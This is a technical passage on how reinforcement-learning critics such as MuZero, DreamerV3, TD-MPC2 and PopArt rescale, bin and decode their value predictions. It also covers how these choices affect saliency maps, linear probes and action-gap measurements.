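The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking of the lower three versions means little. Removing the limit did the most harm in the easier tasks, because a good policy there earns consistently high returns, and dividing by their small standard deviation pushes the targets outside the support. The cycle has the same combination of a large offset and a small spread. Lee and colleagues chose not to subtract the offset because shifting rewards can change the best policy in episodic tasks.

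Even after multiplying by the stored factor, a SimbaV2 value includes both predicted reward and SAC's bonus for keeping actions random, because the bonus is part of the critic's target. Two critics trained with different bonuses can therefore assign different values to the same state even if their policies earn the same reward. The factor also has to be stable, as in PPO's reward scaling.

*Momba* (2026) adapts SimbaV2's scaling to tasks with several objectives, such as speed and energy use. It scales each objective's rewards by the largest return seen for that objective, so that all returns lie between −v_max and v_max. Suppose the largest returns for two objectives are 1000 and 10. Equal weights on the scaled rewards then make one raw unit of the second objective count as much as 100 raw units of the first. Recovering raw values requires rescaling each objective's value by its own factor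 before adding them, which is impossible if the critic learned only the combined total.

Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, train the two ends of an HL-Gauss support together with the network. Their loss penalises both a wide support and any part of a target's bell curve that falls outside it, so the ends move outwards when returns grow. The method matched a fixed support on most control tasks and did better on some, most clearly with humanoid robots. It removes the need to guess the range of returns, but a saved critic's probabilities can't be converted to values without the learned ends. For example, the same probabilities give values 20 percent larger on a support of ±12 than on a support of ±10.

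## Compressed bins in MuZero and DreamerV3

A critic can combine the two preceding schemes by compressing the target with a fixed function and training a categorical head to predict probabilities over bins of the compressed value. Recovering a value in raw units requires averaging over the bins and inverting the function, and the result depends on which is done first. Suppose a head puts half of its probability on a return of 0 and half on 1000. Converting the bins to raw units and then averaging gives 500. Averaging first and then inverting gives 273 if the function is the square-root transform h, and 30.6 if it is the logarithm that DreamerV3 uses. MuZero averages first. DreamerV3 averaged first in 2023 and has converted the bins first since 2024.

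### MuZero's 601 bins

MuZero chooses its moves by tree search, using a learned model of the environment. Its network predicts a reward for each imagined step and a value for each imagined state. On Atari, MuZero compresses the target for each prediction with h, using R2D2's ε of 0.001, and writes the result as two-hot weights on 601 bins, one for every integer from −300 to 300 (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019, appendix). It also uses R2D2's discount of 0.997.

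For state A of the three-state cycle at γ = 0.99, the steps are:

1. Compress the target: h(101.0) = 9.201.
2. Encode it as a weight of 0.799 on bin 9 and 0.201 on bin 10.
3. Train the head's softmax probabilities towards these weights with cross-entropy.
4. To read the value, average the bin numbers under the predicted probabilities, which gives 9.201.
5. Apply h⁻¹, which gives 101.0.

State B compresses to 9.099, so its weight on bin 10 is 0.099. The difference of 2 in raw value shifts ten percentage points of probability between the same two bins.

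MuZero averages the bins (step 4) before converting to raw units (step 5), so its readout has the same noise bias as R2D2's. But its head retains information that a single output loses. For the 0-or-1000 return, it learns a probability of 0.5 on bin 0, 0.18 on bin 31 and 0.32 on bin 32. Anyone with the saved network can convert those bins to raw units before averaging, which gives 500.1.

This repair works only for noise in the targets. On Atari, MuZero adds up ten steps of reward and bootstraps from the value its search found at the state after them. The search computed that value with the biased readout, so decoding the head differently afterwards can't remove the bias from the target.

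(The printed formula for h puts the term εx inside the bracket that the sign multiplies. Positive returns are unaffected, but −1000 would become −29.6 instead of −31.6. Below about −250,000 the function would turn back on itself and have no inverse. Code should follow Pohlen and colleagues' version.)

MuZero's designers found cross-entropy more stable than squared error when rewards and values vary in scale, though they give no figures. In chess, Go and shogi, where the only result is a loss, draw or win (−1, 0 or 1) and γ is 1, they used a single output and squared error. The supplement to the journal version, *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020), lists the same split. A MuZero critic for a board game therefore needs neither bins nor h⁻¹.

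### The ceiling on MuZero's values

An average over the bins can't exceed the top bin, so the largest value that MuZero can output is h⁻¹(300). The quadratic equation for the inverse becomes

0.001u² + u − 301.001 = 0

The positive root is u = 242.29, so the critic's ceiling is u² − 1, or about 58,700. At γ = 0.997, the discounted sum of a constant reward is 333 times the reward, so the critic reaches its ceiling at a constant reward of 176 points per decision (58,700 × 0.003).

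Average values in Atari games probably stay below this ceiling. MuZero's highest mean score in the 2020 supplement is 1,674,767, in Atlantis. Episodes last at most 108,000 frames, and MuZero makes one decision every four frames, so a full-length episode has 27,000 decisions. Over an episode of that length, the score works out to 62 points per decision and an average value of about 20,700. The ceiling could still matter if the points came in bursts or the games ended much sooner.

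With a longer horizon, returns in Atlantis would exceed the ceiling, even with the same bins and the same play. At γ = 0.999, a steady 59 points per decision is enough to reach it. MuZero's heads also can't output anything below −58,700, so they can't represent the reward of −1,000,000 that Schaul and colleagues observed when the score counter in Asterix reset.

### A second rescaling inside the search

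At each node of its search tree, MuZero picks the action with the largest sum of two terms. One is Q, the average value found so far by trying that action. The other is an exploration bonus, which is larger for actions that the policy network considers likely and shrinks as the search tries them more often. Earlier board-game programs could add the two directly because their values were bounded. On Atari, a Q in the thousands would swamp the bonus, so MuZero first rescales it:

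Q̄ = (Q − min)/(max − min)

The minimum and maximum are the smallest and largest Q-values in the current search tree. Dividing by a game's maximum score would also work, but requires knowing that score in advance.

Suppose a tree contains three actions whose values match those of the cycle's states. The rescaled values of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0.47 at γ = 0.9, and 1, 0 and 0.50 at γ = 0.99. Rescaling removes the offset, and the discount has little effect on the result.

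The formula has no lower limit on the range, so if the values in a tree run from 100.00 to 100.01, it stretches them to run from 0 to 1. A tiny error in the value network can then become a large difference in the search. A rescaled value of 1 means only that the action is the best in its tree. Recovering the raw value from a logged Q̄ requires that tree's minimum and maximum.

The rescaling does not affect the saved critic because it applies only when the search selects actions. The search values that MuZero trains on remain in raw units.

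### Symlog and the discount

DreamerV3 also learns a model of its environment, called a world model, but doesn't search with it. Instead, the model generates short imagined trajectories, and an actor and a critic learn from those. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, used one set of hyperparameters, including a discount of 0.997, for more than 150 tasks, from robot control to Minecraft. The critic therefore had to work with returns of very different sizes. Their compressing function and its inverse are

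symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x|+1)
symexp(x) = sign(x)(e^|x| − 1)

Unlike h, symlog has no constant that a reader needs to know. Its slope is 1/(|x|+1), so it leaves small returns almost unchanged and compresses large ones more strongly than h does. Returns of 100 and 1000 become 4.62 and 6.91, and any tenfold increase in a large return adds about 2.3. For example, if a task gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the value by 10 but adds only about 2.3 to the compressed number.

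The stronger compression also does more to flatten the differences between states when the offset is large.

| γ | symlog(A) | symlog(B) | Gap under symlog | Gap under h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.491 | 2.299 | 0.191 | 0.319 |
| 0.99 | 4.625 | 4.605 | 0.020 | 0.102 |
| 0.999 | 6.910 | 6.908 | 0.002 | 0.034 |

A tenfold longer horizon shrinks the gap by a factor of about 10 under symlog and about 3 under h.

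DreamerV3 has 255 bins, spaced 0.157 apart from −20 to 20 in symlog units. In raw units, at large values, each bin is about 17 percent above the one before it. The top bin is at e²⁰ − 1, or about 485 million, so at γ = 0.997 a task would have to give a reward of about 1.5 million per step to reach it. Covering this range with 255 bins leaves wide gaps between bins at high values. The table shows the bins just below and just above each of four returns.

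| Return | MuZero's nearest bins | DreamerV3's nearest bins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 and 2.99 | 0.37 and 0.60 |
| 100 | 97 and 117 | 95 and 112 |
| 1000 | 962 and 1,022 | 872 and 1,021 |
| 50,000 | 49,812 and 50,121 | 44,700 and 52,400 |

Coarser bins, like a wider C51 support, turn the same gap in value into a smaller shift in probability. When bins are averaged in raw units, the gap between A and B shifts 12 percentage points of probability at γ = 0.99 and 1.3 points at γ = 0.999.

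### Two critics called DreamerV3

Hafner and colleagues released the DreamerV3 paper in January 2023 and revised it in April 2024. The critic has 255 bins at the same raw positions in both versions. In the formulas below, bᵢ is the position of bin i in symlog units and pᵢ is its probability.

| | January 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hot encoding of | symlog(return) | the raw return |
| Readout | symexp(Σ pᵢbᵢ) | Σ pᵢ symexp(bᵢ) |
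| Weight on the upper bin for A, γ = 0.99 | 0.369 | 0.351 |
| Value of A, γ = 0.99 | 101.0 | 101.0 |
| Value of the 0-or-1000 return | 30.6 | 500 |

The first critic averages 0 and 6.91 to get 3.45, which symexp converts to 30.6. This equals √(1 × 1001) − 1, so the critic takes a geometric mean where it should take an arithmetic one.

When the return is certain, using the wrong formula causes only a small error. For state A, decoding a 2024 critic with the 2023 formula gives 100.7 instead of 101.0. An error that small is easy to miss, so deterministic tasks are a poor check on the readout.

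For the 0-or-1000 return, the two heads learn almost the same probabilities, so nearly all of the difference comes from the readout. Decoding the 2023 head with the 2024 formula gives about 501. As with MuZero, this corrects only for the noise in the last target, because an agent that averages in symlog units during training also bootstraps from values that are too low. In the earlier task, which pays 100 with 1 percent probability at every step, the true value at γ = 0.99 is 100. With one-step targets, the symlog critic settles at about 59, compared with 81 for the square-root critic. DreamerV3's targets mix predictions from up to 15 imagined steps, so its exact error would differ.

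The critic learns mainly from imagined rewards, so it also depends on the world model's reward predictor. A reward of 100 with a probability of 1 percent averages 1, but a predictor that averages in symlog units outputs 0.047 after converting back to raw units. This error disappears if the imagined state already shows whether the reward has arrived, because there is only one outcome to predict. The 2024 version is inconsistent about how the reward predictor is trained. One passage describes squared error in symlog units, while others describe the same raw-unit bins as the critic's.

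Hafner and colleagues introduce the 2024 head for targets that may be random, such as rewards and returns. They keep symlog with squared error for other quantities, such as the numerical observations that the world model reconstructs.

Averaging in raw units makes the value more sensitive to small errors in the probabilities. If a 2024 critic mistakenly puts one millionth of its probability on the top bin, the value rises by 485. The same error barely changes the value in the 2023 design, because the top bin enters the average as only 20.

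Rounding is also a problem. Both versions start training with the head's output weights at zero, which gives every bin the same probability, so the positive and negative bins should cancel to exactly 0. But the top bin contributes 1.9 million, and 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 0.125 apart, so adding the bins in a poor order can leave an error larger than many real rewards. Hafner and colleagues recommend summing the positive and negative bins separately, from small to large, and then combining the totals.

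The evidence for these heads is mostly about performance in play. In the 2024 version, Hafner and colleagues removed one technique at a time on 14 tasks. The binned reward and value heads mattered on average, but less than the world model's training objective or the return normalization described below. Each technique was critical for some tasks and made no difference for others. They also tried R2D2's transform and found it less effective on average. (They call that transform asymmetric, which fits the misprinted formula in the MuZero appendix but not Pohlen and colleagues' original.)

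The 2023 version also reports scores on BSuite, a set of small diagnostic tasks, some of which have variants with rescaled or noisy rewards.

| Task | Original | Rescaled rewards | Noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | 0.970 | 0.977 | 0.571 |
| Mountain car | 0.949 | 0.948 | 0.590 |
| Cart-pole | 0.853 | 0.779 | 0.664 |
| Bandit | 0.859 | 0.680 | 0.602 |
| MNIST digits | 0.762 | 0.477 | 0.416 |

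Rescaling did not reduce scores in Catch and mountain car but reduced the others, so the 2023 agent was not fully insensitive to scale. Noise reduced scores more than rescaling did in every row. A readout biased by noise might produce this result, but noise makes learning harder for any agent, and the experiment did not compare the two readouts.

### The return scale in the actor's loss

DreamerV3 has another normalization that is easy to mistake for part of the critic. Its actor learns from advantages and also gets a small bonus for keeping its actions random. The weight on this bonus is fixed at 3×10⁻⁴ in every task, so large rewards would make it negligible. Hafner and colleagues therefore divide each advantage by a return scale:

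(R − v)/max(1, S)

R is the return estimated from an imagined trajectory and v is the critic's prediction, both in raw units. S is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in a batch, smoothed by a running average with a decay of 0.99.

The scale S is not part of the critic's targets or readout, so a critic value of 101 already means 101 units of reward. Multiplying it by S, as if S were σ in PopArt, would be a mistake.

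In the cycle, a batch with equal numbers of the three states gives S = 2.10 at γ = 0.9 and 2.01 at γ = 0.99. Both percentiles include the offset, so it cancels when they are subtracted, and a longer horizon barely changes the size of the actor's updates. For the 0-or-1000 return, S is 1000, and with a correct value of 500 the actor's advantages are −0.5 and +0.5.

Percentiles ignore rare outcomes. If the return is 1000 with a probability of 1 percent and otherwise 0, both percentiles are usually 0 and the divisor is 1. The actor then receives an unscaled advantage of 990 for a win. Hafner and colleagues explain that the divisor has a lower limit of 1 because the spread of returns is close to zero when rewards are sparse, and dividing by it would magnify the critic's small errors. MuZero's search has no such lower limit on its divisor.

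The actor's loss also helps explain how an agent can play well with a biased critic. In the 0-or-1000 example, the 2023 readout would replace 500 with 30.6, making the average advantage positive instead of zero. But v is the same for every action in a state, so an error in it doesn't change the average direction of the actor's update, though it may make the updates noisier. Errors in the later values from which the agent computes R do more lasting damage, because they can differ between actions.

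### Testing the techniques in PPO

*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* tested whether these techniques work outside DreamerV3. It added symlog, two-hot bins, percentile scaling and two other techniques to an established PPO implementation. The tests covered 57 Atari games, with and without reward clipping, and 35 simulated control tasks whose returns always lie between 0 and 1000. The main comparisons used three runs per Atari game and five per control task.

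With clipped rewards, PPO scored about the same with all the techniques as with none. Without clipping, using all the techniques recovered most of the performance that ordinary PPO lost. On the control tasks, PPO did worse with the techniques.

Symlog accounted for most of the benefit. On its own, it greatly improved PPO on Atari with true rewards, and it was the only technique whose removal from the full set hurt performance there. When rewards were already clipped or bounded, adding symlog alone made PPO slightly worse.

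Two-hot bins did not help PPO, even when combined with symlog. Without symlog, the experimenters had to choose one range for a whole set of tasks, and they used ±15,000 for Atari with true rewards. With 255 bins, neighbouring bins are then 118 apart, which is very coarse for a game like Pong, where each point is worth 1. In Breakout, the only game in which they varied the bins, scores rose with the number of bins up to an optimum and then slowly declined. Reducing the range to ±1 hurt surprisingly little, which fits C51's good play despite its low cap on values.

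The PPO critic used the 2023 readout, which applies symexp after averaging, so its poor results with two-hot bins are not evidence against the 2024 head. These results are also consistent with Farebrother and colleagues' Atari results for two-hot.

As in DreamerV3, percentile scaling changed only the advantages, not the critic's targets. It needed a slower running average than DreamerV3's, with a decay of 0.995 for control and 0.999 for Atari, because faster updates could make returns on the control tasks fall to 0. It worked best when combined with PPO's usual standardization of the advantages in each batch. If standardization comes after percentile scaling, it cancels any factor shared by the whole batch, which could explain why percentile scaling made little difference on Atari.

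### Later agents and saved critics

Both readouts are still in use. TD-MPC2, a control agent from 2023, averages over its bins before applying symexp. It has 101 bins from −10 to 10 in symlog units, so its values can't exceed about 22,000. It sets the discount for each task between 0.95 and 0.995 based on episode length, so two TD-MPC2 critics with the same bins and readout can have different horizons.

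The 2025 *Nature* version of DreamerV3 and its successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), both keep the raw-unit average of the 2024 revision. Dreamer 4 doesn't need S because its actor uses only the sign of each advantage. Simulus, the agent in *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025), predicts both rewards and returns by classification. That description is compatible with averaging either before or after inversion, so decoding its values requires checking the code.

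Reimplementations also differ. *SymExpTwoHot*, from PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library TorchRL, follows the 2024 design, with both its 255 bins and their average in raw units. But TorchRL's DreamerV3 value loss defaults to squared error in symlog units, with two-hot bins as an option, so a critic trained with the default has a single output. *Symlog and Twohot Encoding*, from the small independent library rl4burn, puts its 255 bins in symlog space, as in the 2023 design.

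The discount can also be set in more than one place. TorchRL's value loss has its own γ (default 0.99) that controls how much weight the loss gives later imagined steps. The actor's loss has a value estimator with a separate γ. PyTorch recommends linking the two so that they stay equal. If they differ in a saved configuration, the value estimator's γ determines the effective horizon of the values.

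The table lists each design's readout and the value it produces for the 0-or-1000 return, assuming the head has fitted the sampled returns exactly.

| Critic | Outputs per value | Readout | 0-or-1000 return |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, Atari | 601 | average, then h⁻¹ | 273 |
| DreamerV3, 2023 | 255 | average, then symexp | 30.6 |
| DreamerV3, 2024 onwards | 255 | average of raw bins | 500 |
| TorchRL's default for DreamerV3 | 1 | symexp | 30.6 |
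| TD-MPC2 | 101 | average, then symexp | 30.6 |

The number of outputs is the first thing to check when identifying the critic in a saved checkpoint, but it can't distinguish the two DreamerV3 designs, because their heads have the same shape. The weights file may not include the bin positions either. The training configuration usually identifies the design. The official DreamerV3 code called the 2023 head `symlog_disc` and calls the later one `symexp_twohot`. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* found the 2023 code consistent with the first version of the DreamerV3 paper.

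If the names are unclear but the code survives, one artificial input can show whether the decoder averages before or after converting to raw units. Counting the 255 bins from zero, bin 127 stands for a return of 0 and bin 171 for about 1,021. With half of the probability on each, a decoder that averages before converting outputs 31, and one that averages after converting outputs 510. This test examines only the decoder, so the code must come from the same version as the weights.

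If only the weights are available, the remaining option is to compare the critic's values with actual returns. States whose outcomes are certain don't help, because both formulas give nearly the same value for them. The best states are several steps before a large random reward. A well-trained 2024 critic, decoded with a raw average, should match the mean discounted return from those states. A 2023 critic's values will tend to be too low there with either formula, because it was trained on targets that already contained the bias.

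## What rescaling does to gradients, probes and action gaps

Researchers also examine trained critics to find out which parts of an observation raise or lower the predicted return. A saliency map shows how strongly each part of the input affects one of the network's outputs. A linear probe is a weighted sum of internal activations, fitted without changing the network, that predicts some quantity such as the value. Researchers also commonly measure the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. All three results can differ depending on whether the researcher uses the head's output or the value in raw units. The rules for converting between the two are derived from calculus, not from experiments.

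### Gradients through a compressed output

The simplest saliency map is a gradient, the rate at which an output changes with each part of the input x. Suppose a critic has a single output y = g(v), where v is the raw value and g is h or symlog. The chain rule gives ∂y/∂x = g′(v) · ∂v/∂x, so

∂v/∂x = (∂y/∂x) / g′(v)

The gradient of the raw value is the output's gradient divided by the slope of the transform. At a value of 100, the slope is 0.0508 for h and 1/101 for symlog, so the raw gradient is 19.7 times the output's gradient with h and 101 times with symlog.

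| Raw value | Factor for h (ε = 0.001) | Factor for symlog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 11 |
| 100 | 19.7 | 101 |
| 1000 | 59.5 | 1001 |

Within one state, rescaling multiplies every pixel's gradient by the same factor, so the gradient map keeps its pattern and signs. An average over states does not keep them, because the factor differs between states. Suppose one object has a raw gradient of 1 in a state worth 9, another has a raw gradient of 10 in a state worth 999, and neither has any effect elsewhere. Averaged over the two states, the raw gradients are 0.5 and 5, so the second object matters ten times more. The gradients of a symlog output average 0.05 and 0.005, so the first object looks ten times more important.

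The discount has a similar effect. In state A of the three-state cycle, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the symlog factor from 12 to 102 and the factor for h from 6.9 to 19.8. An input with the same effect on the raw value in both critics would look about 8.5 times weaker in the γ = 0.99 critic under symlog, and 2.9 times weaker under h.

Some saliency maps use actual changes to the input instead of gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) blur a small patch of the screen and record half the squared change in the critic's value. For small changes, converting this score to the original scale therefore multiplies it by the square of the conversion factor. At a value of 100, that square is 388 for h and about 10,200 for symlog.

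For large changes, no single factor converts rescaled differences to raw ones, and rescaling can alter the relative sizes of effects even within one state. If blurring one patch raises a value from 100 to 150 and blurring another lowers it to 60, the raw changes are 50 and 40, so the first patch has the larger effect. In symlog units the changes are 0.40 and 0.50, so the second patch looks more important. Converting both outputs to raw units before subtracting them fixes this.

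### The value direction under PopArt

PopArt computes the raw value as v = σ(W·f + b) + μ, so the gradient of v with respect to the features f is σW. This gradient points along the value direction, the direction in feature space in which the value rises fastest. The value direction is the same in every state.

When the statistics change, PopArt's correction sets W_new = (σ/σ_new)W. Both scales are positive, so the weights keep their direction and only their length changes. The gradient of the raw value with respect to the features, σW, stays the same. For example, if σ rises from 10 to 500, weights of length 2 shrink to length 0.04, but the gradient has length 20 before and after. Someone who compared only the weight norms of the two checkpoints might wrongly conclude that the critic had become 50 times less sensitive to its features.

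When an experiment edits activations by adding a vector δ to the features, the head's output changes by W·δ and the raw value by σW·δ. Comparing the effects of such edits between checkpoints, or between the games of a multi-task agent, therefore requires the right σ for each. The angle between two value directions needs no correction, because σ changes only the length of a weight vector. Hessel and colleagues let σ range from 0.0001 to one million, so in principle two games with equal raw sensitivity could have weights whose lengths differ by ten orders of magnitude.

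Gradient steps can still rotate W between checkpoints. A change in orientation therefore comes from learning, whereas a change in length can come from learning, normalization or both. Multiplying each weight vector by its own σ removes the effect of normalization, so any remaining change in length comes from learning. PopArt's correction doesn't change the features, so a linear probe for raw value works equally well just before and just after the statistics are updated. A probe for the normalized output needs the same correction as the head.

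Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the gradients of the training loss with respect to the network's weights on 57 Atari games. The sizes of these gradients depend on the size of the errors as well as on how sensitive the value is. PopArt kept them in a narrow band, which is evidence about how easy training was but does not show that the values were equally sensitive to the screen in every game.

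### Gradients of a categorical head

A categorical head with logits ℓᵢ, softmax probabilities pᵢ and bins bᵢ has the value v = Σ pᵢbᵢ. Raising logit i by a small amount raises its own probability at a rate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other probability pⱼ at a rate of pᵢpⱼ. The effect on the value is

∂v/∂ℓᵢ = pᵢbᵢ − pᵢ Σ pⱼbⱼ = pᵢ(bᵢ − v)

and the chain rule then gives

∂v/∂x = Σ pᵢ(bᵢ − v) ∂ℓᵢ/∂x

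A logit has a large effect on the value if its bin has substantial probability and lies far from the current value. For three bins at 0, 500 and 1000, the last three columns show how fast the value changes with each logit.

| Probabilities | Value | Logit of 0 | Logit of 500 | Logit of 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 250 | −150 | +75 | +75 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 750 | −75 | −75 | +150 |
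| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 500 | −250 | 0 | +250 |
| 0.005, 0.99, 0.005 | 500 | −2.5 | 0 | +2.5 |

Raising the middle logit raises the value in the first row, where 500 is above the current average, and lowers it in the second, where 500 is below the average. If the last layer computes each logit as wᵢ·f plus a constant, the value direction is Σ pᵢ(bᵢ − v)wᵢ, which changes with the probabilities from state to state. A researcher who wants to remove or amplify "the value direction" in such a critic therefore has to specify a state or average over a stated set of states. Quantile heads with a linear last layer have a fixed value direction, the average of the weight vectors, because their value is a plain average of the outputs.

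The last two rows have the same value, but their gradients differ by a factor of 100. When a prediction is sharply peaked, the gradient can be small even though a large change in the logits would change the value a lot. In the last row, extrapolating from the gradient gives an increase of 15 in the value when the top logit rises by 6. The actual increase is 334, because most of the probability moves to the top bin. An object that could double the predicted return might therefore barely show up on a gradient map.

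Two-hot critics can show a milder version of this effect when a value lies close to a bin. In MuZero's encoding of the cycle at γ = 0.99, the upper of the two bins has probability 0.201 for A and 0.099 for B. The states are worth almost the same, but the same small change in the difference between the two logits moves A's raw value 1.8 times as far as B's. A trained network may compensate with steeper logits near a bin, so real maps may not show this pattern.

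The formula gives the raw gradient when the bins are in raw units, as in DreamerV3's 2024 design. MuZero's bins are in compressed units, so the formula gives the gradient of the compressed value, and dividing it by the slope of the transform gives the raw gradient.

When a critic's bins are in raw units, probabilities too small to affect the value could still dominate its saliency map. DreamerV3's outermost bins are at about ±485 million. Suppose the critic correctly values state A at 101 but also puts a probability of one in a hundred million on each of these two bins. Their contributions to the value cancel, but the value's derivative is 4.85 with respect to the top logit and −4.85 with respect to the bottom one. For the two bins that encode the value, the derivative is only about 3.7 in magnitude. One could check for this problem by leaving out the extreme bins and seeing whether the map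 changes.

Training would do little to correct such tiny probabilities. With cross-entropy, the loss gradient for each logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability, a difference of one hundred-millionth here. Hafner and colleagues point out that their loss depends on the probabilities and not on the bin positions, so the size of the training gradients doesn't depend on the size of the targets. A value can therefore be very sensitive to its logits even when the training gradients are small.

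### Action gaps, prediction errors and probe scores

PopArt's normalization, h and symlog are all strictly increasing, so the head's outputs rank the actions in a state in the same order as the recovered raw values. With compressed bins, this assumes one fixed readout order. Many other measurements remain valid under PopArt's shift and scale but not under a nonlinear transform such as h or symlog.

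| Measurement | PopArt, one task | h or symlog |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of actions in a state | same | same |
| Sign of the value | can change | same |
| Pattern of a gradient map in one state | same | same |
| Average of gradient maps over states | same up to a factor | different weights |
| Ratio between two action gaps | same | can reverse |
| R² of a linear probe | same | can change |
| Mean absolute error | smaller by a factor of σ | different weights |

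For example, suppose the two best actions have values of 12 and 10 in one state, and 1010 and 1000 in another. The raw gaps are 2 and 10, but they become 0.29 and 0.17 under h, and 0.17 and 0.01 under symlog. Choosing the second-best action loses more return in the second state, even though the gap in the head's output is smaller there.

Which gap to report depends on the question. Van Seijen and colleagues measured the gap after taking the logarithm of the values, because their hypothesis was about what the network has to learn. Their measure of unevenness uses the logarithm of the gap, so multiplying every gap by a constant doesn't change it, and it would be the same before and after PopArt. The raw gap is the one to use for measuring how much return a mistake loses.

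Prediction errors in rescaled units also correspond to different raw errors, depending on the transform and the value. An output that is 0.1 too high at a value of 100 means a raw error of about 2 under h and 10.6 under symlog. At a value of 1000, the errors are about 6 and 105. The discount again complicates comparisons. A raw error of 1 on state A is about 0.08 in symlog units at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99, so the critic with the longer horizon would look more accurate despite having the same raw error.

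A linear probe's score depends on whether it predicts v or symlog(v), because symlog is curved and a weighted sum of features can usually match only one of them. Suppose the values 1, 10, 100 and 1000 are equally common and the features contain only the compressed value. A probe for the compressed value has a perfect R² (the fraction of variance it explains). A probe for the raw value has an R² of 0.97 if the compression is h and 0.73 if it is symlog, even though the features determine the value exactly in both cases. The difference nearly vanishes if all the values lie close together, as in the cycle at γ = 0.99, because a short piece of either curve is almost straight.

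### What studies of trained critics have measured

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020), the most detailed attribution study of a critic, avoids most of these problems because the critic's head is a single plain output. Its PPO agent was trained on CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is a fixed bonus for reaching a coin. The paper expresses values as a discounted probability of success, with γ = 0.999, so a value of 94 percent could mean a 94 percent chance of getting the coin at once, or certain success about 62 steps later.

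They used integrated gradients to trace the value to a hidden layer. This method adds up the gradients along a straight path from zero activation to the actual activations, and credits each activation with part of the change in value. The credits sum to the difference between the value of the observation and the value at zero activation. Because the method uses gradients from the whole path, it can detect effects that the gradient at the end point misses, such as the hidden sensitivity in the three-bin example.

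Credits computed on a compressed output can't be converted to the original scale afterwards, because the slope of the compression changes along the path. If the value rises from 10 to 100, the credits for a symlog output sum to 2.2. Multiplying that sum by the conversion factor at the end point gives 224, but the true total is 90. The function therefore has to include the inverse transform before the credits are computed.

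The method exposed individual mistakes. At one point, the value jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because the network misidentified a curved shape in the background as a coin. At another, it fell from 94 to 85 percent, mainly because the network misidentified the crouching agent as a buzzsaw.

To test their interpretation, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights to remove the direction that seemed to detect buzzsaws. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent of levels, while other failures hardly changed. Removing the direction for enemies moving left raised failures caused by those enemies from 0.16 to 4.69 percent. These results don't depend on the critic's units because they count failed levels. Making buzzsaws invisible to the original agent raised buzzsaw failures to 32.20 percent, so the edits were only partly effective.

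Such causal checks matter even when a head has one fixed direction, because an attribution in the correct units may not be causal. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers and also end in a single output. A component's contribution along the head's weight vector did not predict how much it mattered when he intervened on it, with an average rank correlation of −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in another.

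Other studies rescale their maps of value gradients. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), also on CoinRun, divides each map by its largest absolute entry. *TDHook* (2025) does the same for gradients of a chess network's estimated probability of winning. This division cancels the slope of a compressed scalar head, so the maps would look the same with or without the conversion. The division also removes differences between states in how sensitive the value was. The CoinRun maps therefore support the finding that the wall at the end of the level seemed to matter more than the coin, but they can't show how much either was worth.

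Greydanus and colleagues compared the strength of saliency maps across time, using an Atari agent that was trained with γ = 0.99 and outputs an uncompressed value. In Breakout, the critic's map was nearly blank shortly before the agent began to tunnel through the bricks. Twenty frames later the map highlighted the left side of the wall, and it kept doing so for the next 70 frames. With a compressed head, part of such a change could come from a change in the value itself. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) uses the same squared measure to compare two different agents. For small blurs, it is safe to compare which regions are bright in the two agents' maps, but comparing their brightness requires common units.

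When a critic outputs one value per action, a saliency map may show what affects the level of the values or what affects the choice between actions. An object that raises every action's value equally has no effect on the action gap. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) tested five methods and found that SARFA worked best for action values, while Occlusion Sensitivity and RISE were better suited to the value of the state.

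In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) report some results that would survive a curved transform and some that would not. They trained PPO with γ = 0.99 on Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft. Crafter gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent completes each of 22 achievements and ±0.1 for changes in health. They then changed one part of an observation at a time and compared the critic's values.

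Most of their tests use only the order of the values. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, and in 95.61 percent of 3,483 states the critic gave the combination of diamond and pickaxe a higher value than either alone or neither. A ripe plant had a higher value than an unripe one in 99.31 percent of cases. Taking the symlog of the critic's values would leave these percentages unchanged, but it would change the average difference for the plant, which was 0.652.

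Another test compared how much visible water raised the value at different levels of health and water reserves. In 82.25 percent of 9,473 states, the increase was largest when both were low. A compressed output could produce this pattern by itself. Suppose water raises the value from 1 to 3 for a weak agent and from 10 to 13 for a healthy one. The healthy agent gains more in raw units (3 versus 2), but the weak agent gains more in symlog units (0.69 versus 0.24).

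Naderi and colleagues also found negative values in 71.84 percent of the states just before the agent walked into lava, which ends the episode without a penalty. Both h and symlog preserve the sign of a value, so neither would change this percentage. A negative normalized output from a PopArt critic would mean only that the state was worth less than average.

Studies fit linear probes to different targets. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) fits them to the critic head's output, and probes applied to one grid square at a time explain 41.0 to 79.2 percent of that output's variance, depending on the layer. *Value Probes* (2026) fits its probes to a discounted score that a language model assigns to conversations, so their outputs are in units of that score. Neither kind of probe necessarily predicts the environment's return in raw units.

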